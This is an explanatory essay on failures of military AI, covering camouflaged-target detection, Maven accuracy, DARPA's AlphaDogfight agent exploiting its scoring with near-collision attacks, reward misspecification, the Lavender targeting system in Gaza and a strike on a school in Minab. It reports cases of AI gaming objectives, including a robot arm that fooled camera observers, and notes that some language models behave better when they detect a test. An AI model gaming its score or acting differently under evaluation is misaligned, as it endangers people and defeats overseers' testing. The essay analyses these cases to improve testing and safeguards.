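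This is an anecdote, and there is no published count of how often the machine detected the same Marines when they walked normally. It probably failed to detect them because its training data contained people who were walking and recognisable as people.

When crews use a detector to avoid firing on civilians, a missed detection can get someone killed. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes a planned US drone strike in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. The Pentagon's Maven software found the shepherd in the same video in under a second. A crew could reasonably come to rely on software that fast, and the software might then miss a shepherd bent under a load of branches.

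### What tests have found since

Camouflage still makes detectors much less accurate. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding vehicles and naming them correctly, was 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Using an image generator to paint camouflage onto some training pictures raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, which recovered a little under half of the loss. Putting plain black bars across the pictures instead raised it to 62.6, so practice with partly hidden vehicles accounted for much of the gain. The test photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicles were clearly visible, and a drone's view would probably be harder.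 Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

The most quoted accuracy figures for a system in service are for Maven, which combines satellite, drone and other data to find targets. Military Times reported in March 2026, citing Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, the 60% came from tests, the analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and the training data emphasised deserts. The figures date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the current software. Neither account gives the number of test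 images or specifies whether people and software saw the same ones.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many false alarms there are. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten wrong detections per square kilometre. At that rate, it would make 1,000 wrong detections over 100 square kilometres. If the area held 50 tanks and the software found them all, about 95% of its detections would still be wrong, which is the same base-rate problem as with Patriot. People can remove many of these errors. An officer of the corps told Air & Space Forces Magazine that results exceeded 95% in a test where the software showed analysts where to look.

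Maven's accuracy also depended heavily on place and season. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that in early 2022 the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered new images and had contractors retrain the models overnight. Detection improved, but each new version was in effect a new recogniser, and retraining that quickly leaves little time for testing.

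### Tests that could expose the fault

Someone other than the developer should collect the test data, in places and with sensors the developer did not use. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that repeated tuning can fit a model to its validation setting. A weapon trained on many landscapes but checked only in temperate Europe may then do badly in the tropics, even though its training covered them. Independent data lose their value once developers tune to them, and do not help if the second team films on the same range. Some data, such as pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles, are hard to get.

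Testers should also vary the sensor, angle, weather and disguise, first one at a time and then together. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) has a data set suited to part of this. Several kinds of sensor recorded the same camouflaged vehicles at the same moment, so a drop in performance between sensors cannot come from a change of scene. Shaya's blanked-out images provide another check and need only two extra training runs. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, and four sensors, six angles, five kinds of weather and four disguises already make 480. Artificial images can fill some gaps but may get the disguise wrong. Stein and colleagues generated pictures of multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, but the pictures gave no benefit until the team tuned the generator on real examples.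 Testers can also vary only what they think of, and they may overlook unusual behaviour such as somersaults.

Calibration tests need labelled examples from the new conditions. The usual repair, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores by one constant. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that this method assumes the examples used to set the constant resemble those the software will encounter in use. A good overall result can also hide a class that the software gets badly wrong. Better calibration does not restore accuracy either. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment with street scenes in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Better calibration would still have helped in Simpson's case, because a program that reported 25% confidence would have given nobody a reason to fire.

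Another safeguard is a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains that testers score it by how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar examples. Adding such warnings can also improve confidence scores, and in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) it cut a measure of overconfidence from 27.0 to 11.2 under changed conditions. But testers choose the unfamiliar examples, so a high score may not carry over to others. The inputs a detector finds unfamiliar are also not always the ones the recogniser gets wrong. A cardboard box is an ordinary object and might raise no flag, while in a new country nearly everything might, and crews would soon ignore the warnings.

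Shaya proposes a simpler rule for radar, where operators always know the angle of an image. Software would compare that angle with the angles in the training images for each possible class, and pass the image to an analyst if the gap was large. This would automatically check one part of the operating envelope, the conditions in which a system has been shown to work. It would probably have sent Simpson's near-vertical images to a person, however confident the program was. It can't detect problems caused by camouflage or snow, because they don't change the angle of the image.

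## A machine dogfighter and the problem of scoring combat

The Air Force's missile recogniser failed because it misread its images. A machine with perfect information can also behave badly if the score it learned to maximise leaves out something people care about. One did so publicly in August 2020, at the end of DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials. Eight teams had built software agents to fly simulated F-16 fighters in dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). The winning agent, from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

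In the earlier rounds, Heron's agent flew straight at its opponents while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* explains that pilots in training normally may not face off directly or come within 500 feet of each other. The rule prevents accidents and also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. The human pilot had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade these attacks, but never fired a shot.

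### What earned points

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the scoring and the agent that came second, built by Lockheed Martin. The simulation had no bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone in front of the aircraft's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

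(3,000 − d)/2,500.

This gives 0.1 at 2,750 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. The damage was zero at closer range. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight still undecided after 300 seconds was a draw.

Under this rule, a hit from the front counted as much as one from behind, and damage increased as the distance shrank to 500 feet. The published formula has no penalty for a collision or for flying through debris. Within 500 feet, going closer did not change an agent's score, so turning away at 100 feet scored the same as turning away at 400.

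Lockheed's agent shows how small changes in a reward affect tactics. The team trained three flying styles separately, plus a selector that chose among them ten times a second. They rewarded one style for getting behind the opponent. For the other two, they dropped the term for the angle to the opponent's tail, and both learned to attack from every side, including head-on. They penalised only the first style for getting too close, to stop the agent overshooting an aircraft it was chasing. Heron may have trained its agent with different rewards, but the organisers judged both agents by the same rule.

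The agents also knew the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and health, with no sensor error. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), an account by the laboratory that ran the contest, lists this among the contest's unrealistic features. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, warned that the software might have exploited "some weird digital artifact" of the simulation, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*.

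Head-on attacks would clearly be a fault in an F-16 with a pilot inside, but a commander might accept them from a cheap drone that can be traded for an enemy fighter. The contest was meant to test whether software could learn basic dogfighting, and a simple score was reasonable for that. The danger comes when someone reuses the agent or its score for an aircraft whose loss matters.

### How a machine learns the wrong goal

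Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which can be negative. Training adjusts the agent to favour actions that lead to a high total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. The method suits simulated dogfights because they run much faster than real ones, and an agent can practise against older copies of itself. But early in training, an agent rarely gets an opponent in its sights, so it has little reward to learn from. Developers therefore often add smaller rewards for useful steps, such as pointing towards the opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that these added rewards tend to encourage unintended behaviour.

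Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. Let Π be the set of policies a machine could follow. Let S(π) be the score that policy π earns, and H(π) how well it serves the human objective. Training looks for a policy π* such that

S(π*) ≥ S(π) for every π in Π.

This does not guarantee that H(π*) is high. The two measures need not be identical, since a score of S = 2H + 10 would rank every policy exactly as H does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls a specification unsafe if at least one policy that maximises S is unacceptable to the people it is meant to serve. The paper adds that this does not predict what a particular machine will do, because training may not find the maximum and other safeguards may block the action. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a think-tank paper on national security, describes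 a robot arm that people rewarded for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that people watching thought it had grasped the object.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns the wrong goal, even though the score can be correct. The learned goal matches the intended one throughout training, but elsewhere the agent does well on the learned goal and badly on the intended one. CNAS describes an agent trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the course. When testers moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end. Similarly, if a drone were trained to follow enemy convoys on footage in which every convoy was hostile, it could learn to follow convoys of any kind, including aid lorries.

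The two faults need different repairs. A better score would have discouraged Heron's near-collisions, but it would not have helped the coin agent, which needed training courses with the coin in different places. Making either system more capable could make things worse, because the system would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

### A reward for less gunfire

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon rewarded for reducing the gunfire its microphones detect. It begins to attack building sites and fireworks because they are loud too. The numbers below are also hypothetical.

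Suppose a town has ten loud sources, each producing ten detections an hour. People have confirmed that four of them are enemy weapons. The other six are unconfirmed, and most are harmless. A strike on a confirmed weapon kills 0.5 civilians on average, and a strike on an unconfirmed source kills two. Striking all ten sources removes 100 detections an hour and kills 14 civilians. Striking only the confirmed weapons removes 40 and kills two. If the score counts only detections removed, the machine strikes all ten sources, because that earns 100 points instead of 40.

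Suppose the designers subtract w points for each civilian death. The scores are then 100 − 14w for striking everything, 40 − 2w for striking the confirmed weapons, and zero for striking nothing.

| Weight w | Strike all ten | Strike four confirmed | Strike nothing | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 | All ten |
| 4 | 44 | 32 | 0 | All ten |
| 6 | 16 | 28 | 0 | Four confirmed |
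| 25 | −250 | −10 | 0 | Nothing |

The choice changes at w = 5 and again at w = 20. A designer could therefore add a civilian-harm term with w = 4, which treats one death as equal to four detected bangs an hour, and still get a machine that bombs building sites.

The result also depends on how accurately the machine estimates harm. If it estimates only half the true number of deaths, the first threshold rises from 5 to 10, and a machine with w = 6 goes back to striking everything.

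Changing the main measure does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the score counts confirmed weapons destroyed instead of noise. Both plans destroy all four, so they tie, and the score does not favor the one that kills fewer people. Any penalty for deaths, however small, would break the tie. A flat ban on striking unconfirmed sources would work under either measure and with any penalty. It also fits the law better, since the duty of distinction does not allow an attacker to trade civilian lives for a quieter town.

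### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, put learned agents into the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. The agents first flew it in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023, an agent flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily.

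Some of this work filled gaps in the simulation. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could win with turns that might have broken a real aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the team added such a rule before the live flights. Johns Hopkins APL, which had run the 2020 contest, built training rules into the software the agents used to control the jet. Researchers also developed ways to train the agents to follow safety norms and to test whether they did, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

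Engineers placed automatic "safety trips" around the agents. The War Zone describes these as code that sets flight limits, helps avoid collisions and restricts the use of weapons. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the trips let engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours. A safety pilot on board could also disconnect the agent.

The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet, four times the training minimum that Heron's simulated fighter had violated. The agents broke no training rules, and the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

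This is good evidence that engineers can contain a fault they know about. It is weaker evidence that the agents had learned to fly safely, because the Air Force does not appear to have published how often the safety trips intervened. The agents could have had the same clean record even if the trips had repeatedly corrected them. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials also withheld the win–loss record, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rules reduced the agents' fighting ability. At the time, the head of the test pilot school said there was no way to certify aircraft flown by machine learning.

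Later tests have moved closer to combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not yet use real sensors or face uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, agents used live infrared data to steer the jet towards an airborne target, as Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights. Tests that month also included stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users set.

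In 2025, test pilot students and Lockheed Martin also flew agents that had learned to dodge missiles. Aerospace America explains that the agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations, which should make it harder for them to rely on one simulator's quirks. Lockheed reported robust results from more than 100 test points. However, The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) says it is unclear whether engineers retrained the agents between flights. If they did, the results are weaker evidence that skills learned in simulation work in real flight without further training.

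Simulations can also end too early. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small aircraft whose simulated training runs ended when it hit its target. In six real flights against a stationary virtual target, it flew through the target point and kept going. In at least three of them, it then turned sharply to find the target again, something its training had never covered. This did no harm in a test, but what an armed aircraft does after a miss could endanger people near a real target.

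Even the computer running the network can change the outcome of a fight. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on different graphics processors and got outputs that differed by about one millionth. At 50 decisions a second, the differences built up until some wins became losses. The team reduced the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places, but test results from one machine may still not hold on another.

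### Ways to screen an objective

In 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a story about a simulated drone that turned on its own side to score more points, then retracted it, saying it was a thought experiment. Wood (2023) replied in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that finding such behaviour is what testing is for. A drone that did this in a simulation would fail its review, and its designers would have to fix or scrap it. Wood also warned that if every bad result causes a public outcry, developers will learn to hide them.

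AlphaDogfight partly supports this view, because the simulation exposed the head-on attacks and later agents flew under safety rules. But a simulation can reveal a bad behaviour only if the behaviour is possible there and someone recognises it as bad. For example, a simulated drone cannot attack an operator if the programmers did not include one in the simulation.

One screen is to have people outside the team review the objective before training starts, looking for the worst behaviour that could still earn a high score. A pilot reviewing the AlphaDogfight formula this way would probably have noticed that it had no penalty for collisions. Having experts on the team is not enough. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of Lockheed's agent while the team adjusted its rewards, but the goal was to make it fight better.

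Testers should also build scenarios in which the highest-scoring action is not the intended one. For the gunfire system, they could simulate a festival with fireworks and no weapons, where the correct number of strikes is zero. For the dogfighter, they could set up fights in which the quickest kill requires a near-collision, and count how often the agent breaks off. To catch goal misgeneralisation, they need to separate things that always occurred together in training, as the testers did when they moved the coin. Some language models behave better when they detect a test, so these scenarios are less reliable for them.

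The third safeguard is a hard limit outside the learned software, a form of run-time assurance. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on the X-62A. As the aircraft neared a limit, their software blended the pilot's commands with a safe backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight the closer the aircraft got. In 14 test scenarios, it enforced limits on altitude, g-force and location, even when a human pilot deliberately tried to break them. No AI was flying in these tests. However, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports that related software kept a learned controller within its limits in simulation.

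Such a limit works whatever the reason for the dangerous command, but only if the software can measure the quantity being limited. It can easily measure altitude or the distance to a mapped hospital. It can't easily tell whether a loud noise comes from a rifle, so a rule against striking civilians would be only as reliable as the recogniser it depends on.

Colijn and Podar object that "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". They are right that no list of scenarios will cover every way a score can depart from what people want, and reviewers can miss the same things as designers. But their conclusion that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons goes further than their evidence, which is largely imagined scenarios. Designers can also reduce the number of policies open to the machine. If the gunfire system can fire only at sources that a person has confirmed, it cannot bomb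 a building site on its own, even if nobody thought of building sites. This makes the weapon slower, and it can still bomb the site if the person wrongly confirms it as a source of gunfire.

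## Lavender and the scoring of people in Gaza

In April 2024 six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a targeting process in Gaza in which a human spent about 20 seconds checking each target. The journalist Yuval Abraham published their accounts in *Lavender* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies their central claims.

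### The process the officers described

The officers said that before the war the army bombed only senior militants in their homes. Intelligence staff had to establish each man's rank, address and movements, which was feasible for a few dozen names. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, which meant tens of thousands of people. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members.

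The Israeli army used Lavender to identify suspected militants. The software used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned which features known members of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, had in common, and it checked everyone else for those features. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

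Officers chose the rating at which a person was added to the list of potential targets, which held about 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had identified Hamas affiliation with 90% accuracy. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

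Other programs, including one named "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night. Three officers said the air force used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the expensive ones. Two said that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. recalled a limit of 15 that fell to five and then rose again. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for each of a few senior commanders.

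The officers disagreed about how long this went on. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two. Another said it took some weeks before officers were tracking everyone on the list to their homes. It is also unclear how many of the 37,000 the army attacked. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the army's count of 15,000 targets attacked by 10 November 2023. That count probably includes buildings, and if it does, the army had not yet aimed a strike at most of the people on the list.

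### The military's account

The Guardian published the IDF's first reply as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF said it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. It also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

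In a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that a trained analyst must identify the target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander must then decide whether to strike, after weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of that attack. A person's presence in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for any of these steps. In JNS's *No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm*, an Israeli military source adds that planners and legal advisers review each strike, and that commanders cancelled many because of the risk to civilians.

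Fabian reports in *Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous* that the IDF also denies ever giving automatic permission to endanger a fixed number of civilians. It does acknowledge numerical thresholds, which it says determine how senior the approving officer must be, according to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026). It says the officer must still judge whether the harm would be excessive. It blames civilian deaths mainly on Hamas operating among civilians. The officers who spoke to Abraham agreed that Hamas puts tunnels under hospitals and schools, but said the army often bombed men in homes where no military activity was taking place.

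Some of these statements are compatible with the officers' story. AI may never have selected a target on its own, even if a person approved each name in 20 seconds. The accounts conflict directly on whether an analyst had to examine targets independently. The IDF says its rules require this, while the officers say they did not have to do it for junior militants. Both could be partly right, since the IDF is describing its rules and the officers are describing what happened on their shifts.

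The claim that no system predicts membership is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that rated people by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff "determine the threshold". However, he was talking about an operation in 2021, and the magazine does not quote him naming Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British think tank RUSI, is also right that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

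### Testimony since 2024

News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026) describes a later documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, *NAZA*, named after a Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. In it, 24 anonymous Israeli insiders describe AI systems that identified large numbers of suspected low-ranking Hamas members, whom the army then bombed at home.

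The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film shows no independent verification, that its makers did not ask the IDF to respond before release, and that the 24 witnesses speak about different subjects and so do not all corroborate one another. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that the team had interviewed more than 100 people and used leaked classified documents. The Guardian also says, in Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film*, that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Associated Press have confirmed the use of AI and the loosening of safeguards.

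The reported limit of 20 civilians has the best support. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* recounts a separate investigation that drew on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews. The investigation found that an order issued at 1 pm on 7 October let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on low-ranking fighters that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The 90% figure has much less support, because it comes from the officers' accounts of one internal check, and nobody has published the sample.

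### Who counted as a member

Lavender's training labels should have recorded whether each person was a lawful target, which the IDF itself defines as a member of an organised armed group or someone who directly takes part in hostilities. The label "Hamas operative" is a proxy for that status, meaning a more convenient fact used in its place. According to a source who worked with Lavender's data science team, the team used the term loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers.

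This does more damage than adding a few wrong names. If rescue workers are among the examples, the software learns that their pattern of calls is typical of a militant and then gives high ratings to other people who make similar calls. Training on more examples with the same fault would not help.

Lavender also used phones as a proxy, rating people partly on their phone activity, but Gazans often changed phones during the war or gave them to relatives. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. The software also mistook people for militants when they shared a militant's name and nickname.

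People can use poor proxies without any software. A veteran told the newspaper Haaretz that reservists with no intelligence background marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook, according to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

The loose definition may also have affected the accuracy check. The officers said the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, yet the army used the result to decide whom to bomb as a fighter. If the checkers counted a civil defence worker as affiliated, they scored that worker's inclusion on the list as correct, so the share of actual fighters on the list could have been well below 90%.

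### What "90% accurate" can mean

Let R be the number of people a system marks rightly, E the number it marks in error, and M the number of real members it misses. Then

precision = R/(R + E) and recall = R/(R + M).

Precision is the share of people marked as members who really are members, and recall is the share of actual members whom the system marks. Suppose, for illustration, that 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents belonged to armed groups. "90% accurate" could then describe very different systems.

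| What is 90% | Marked rightly | Marked in error | Members missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, with 37,000 people marked | 33,300 | 3,700 | 6,700 |
| Recall | 36,000 | Unknown | 4,000 |
| Correct answers among members and among everyone else | 36,000 | 226,000 | 4,000 |

In the last row, only about 14% of the marks are right, because so few residents are members. This is the base-rate problem that also affected Patriot. Overall accuracy, the share of all residents classified correctly, is even less informative, because a system that marked nobody would score 98%.

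The officers described a sample of people whom Lavender had marked, so their 90% figure was Lavender's precision. It implies about 3,700 errors among 37,000 marks and does not measure recall. With a sample of 400, the true precision would probably lie between 87% and 93%, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people marked in error. A wrong definition or a later change of threshold could affect these figures far more than chance.

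### A threshold that followed demand

B. said that on days without enough targets, officers "attacked at a lower threshold" because superiors were shouting at them to bring more. At times the definition of an operative became broader, and the machine then flagged civil defence workers and police officers. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to make.

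The pressure may have come from the top of the government. Ben Daniel cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. In that account, the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000.

Lowering a threshold usually lowers precision, because the people it adds have weaker evidence against them. Suppose the sample came from a list of 15,000 people, 90% of them correctly marked. If officers then lower the threshold and add 22,000 people, 70% of them correctly marked, the number of errors rises from 1,500 to 8,100 and precision falls to 78%. The 90% measured in the earlier sample would no longer apply to the full list. The officers did not say which threshold the sample used, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

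When a military lowers the threshold because aircraft are idle, it also gives less weight to killing a civilian, for a reason unrelated to the harm. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that Israel routinely ran its systems at confidence levels as low as 80%. That would mean one error in five only if the confidence scores were calibrated, and the newspaper gives no evidence on whether they were.

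### From a mark to a bombed house

Errors could also occur after Lavender marked someone. +972 Magazine reports that software miscounted the civilians in each house, and that the army sometimes bombed a house when the target was not there. A soldier in *NAZA* remembers a bomb that killed a man's two young daughters at home after he had gone out and left his phone there. If Lavender is right about nine people in ten, and the tracking is independently right nine times in ten, the target would be a real member and at home in only 81 of every 100 strikes.

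The human check could not catch most of these errors. Confirming that a voice is male does not reveal that a militant has given his phone to his brother. B. said he had "zero added value as a human". By his account, the procedure no longer required him to look for mistakes, so the problem went beyond automation bias.

Time was scarce, but the reviews could have been longer than 20 seconds. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Thirty people each working that many hours could have spent ten minutes on each name. That is still much less time than the old procedure required, but it might have been enough to check who was using the phone.

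The officers nevertheless had reasons for each step. Fighters hiding among civilians were killing Israeli soldiers, and no staff could investigate tens of thousands of them in the old way. The army tested a sample of the list before relying on it. Once those checks showed that the machine was usually right, more checking looked like wasted effort, and one officer defended reserving it for targets who were senior commanders. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". But the army had taken the sample to judge a tool whose output analysts would check, then used the results to justify removing that check. Without routine reviews, officers were also less likely to notice if precision fell.

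### Mistake or policy

Critics reject the description "without malice". Ben Daniel argues that Israeli leaders stated from the beginning that they intended mass killing, and that AI supplied the means and made each of thousands of strikes look legally defensible. Abraham has said that *NAZA* is about policies, not mistakes. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that finds Lavender breaches the law of armed conflict. One of the 2024 sources thought the rules on casualties had "an element of revenge".

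The IDF calls the accusation of malice false and baseless. In *The airstrikes we canceled*, a reservist who worked in air force planning says that a high estimate of civilian harm led planners to choose a smaller bomb, change the timing, warn residents or drop the strike. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* argues that the film treats intelligence officers' early estimates of civilian harm as final decisions to strike. The Guardian answers that some of its witnesses took part in final authorisation.

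Both sides describe numerical limits, and they may be describing the same rule. A limit of 20 can mean that a mid-ranking officer doesn't need to ask a superior, and he can treat that as permission. It matters whether he then weighed the particular strike. Approval records would show how long officers took to decide and how often they refused a strike.

Better software could have prevented little of the harm. Suppose the air force bombs ten houses, each with one marked man and ten civilians, and one of the ten men is not a militant. The strikes kill 101 civilians. Perfect identification would save the wrongly marked man and the ten people in his house, but the rules would still allow the strikes that kill the other 90.

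The man carrying his brother's phone fits the definition of harm without malice, since nobody wanted to hit him, although the army had knowingly accepted that such errors would happen. The deaths of the 90 are different because they were foreseen and approved, whether or not they were lawful, and it would be wrong to call them a machine failure. Other armies have set different limits on expected civilian deaths. A US general told a defence magazine that in the campaign against Islamic State the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

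### Screens for a system that scores people

Auditors from outside the unit should check the labels before the software is trained on them. They would take a random sample of the "known operatives" and check each one against a written legal definition, without seeing the software's rating. Two auditors would judge each person separately, and their disagreements would show how often the definition is unclear. Later, they should do the same with people the system has marked, and with unmarked people just below the threshold to learn what it misses. However, nobody has a reliable list of secret fighters, and auditors who use the same intelligence files as the unit may repeat its mistakes.

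Testers should also report errors by group. Suppose 2,000 of the 37,000 marked people are civil defence workers, all marked wrongly. Overall precision could still be 90% if about 95% of the other marks were right. A random sample of 400 would include only about 22 of these workers, so testers need to sample separately from civil defence workers, police officers, militants' relatives, people with common names and people who have recently acquired a used phone. About 140 cases from each group would measure a precision near 90% to within five points.

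The threshold should stay fixed until a named officer changes it in writing, and any reduction should require a new sample from the people it adds. Low-ranking staff could then no longer expand the list when targets are scarce. The army is able to move this authority upwards. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage* that by August 2026 it had moved strike approvals in Gaza higher up the chain of command. But senior approval doesn't guarantee restraint if the prime minister is demanding more targets.

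Finally, the software should record how long each review takes, which evidence the reviewer opens and how often the reviewer rejects a target. Reviewers can easily fake the time by leaving a file open. A better test is to insert cases that the testers know are wrong, such as a phone that has changed hands, and count how many the reviewers reject. A reviewer who checks only for a male voice would approve nearly all of these cases. Testers would have to run this as an exercise, cut off from live strikes, with the same workload and pressure as a real shift.

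## Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The US target database listed the building as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, although it had stopped being one about a decade earlier. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that 170 to 264 pupils were at the school, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. A father who had come to collect his two sons, both of whom died, told The Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026) that a teacher was still telephoning other parents when the first missile hit.

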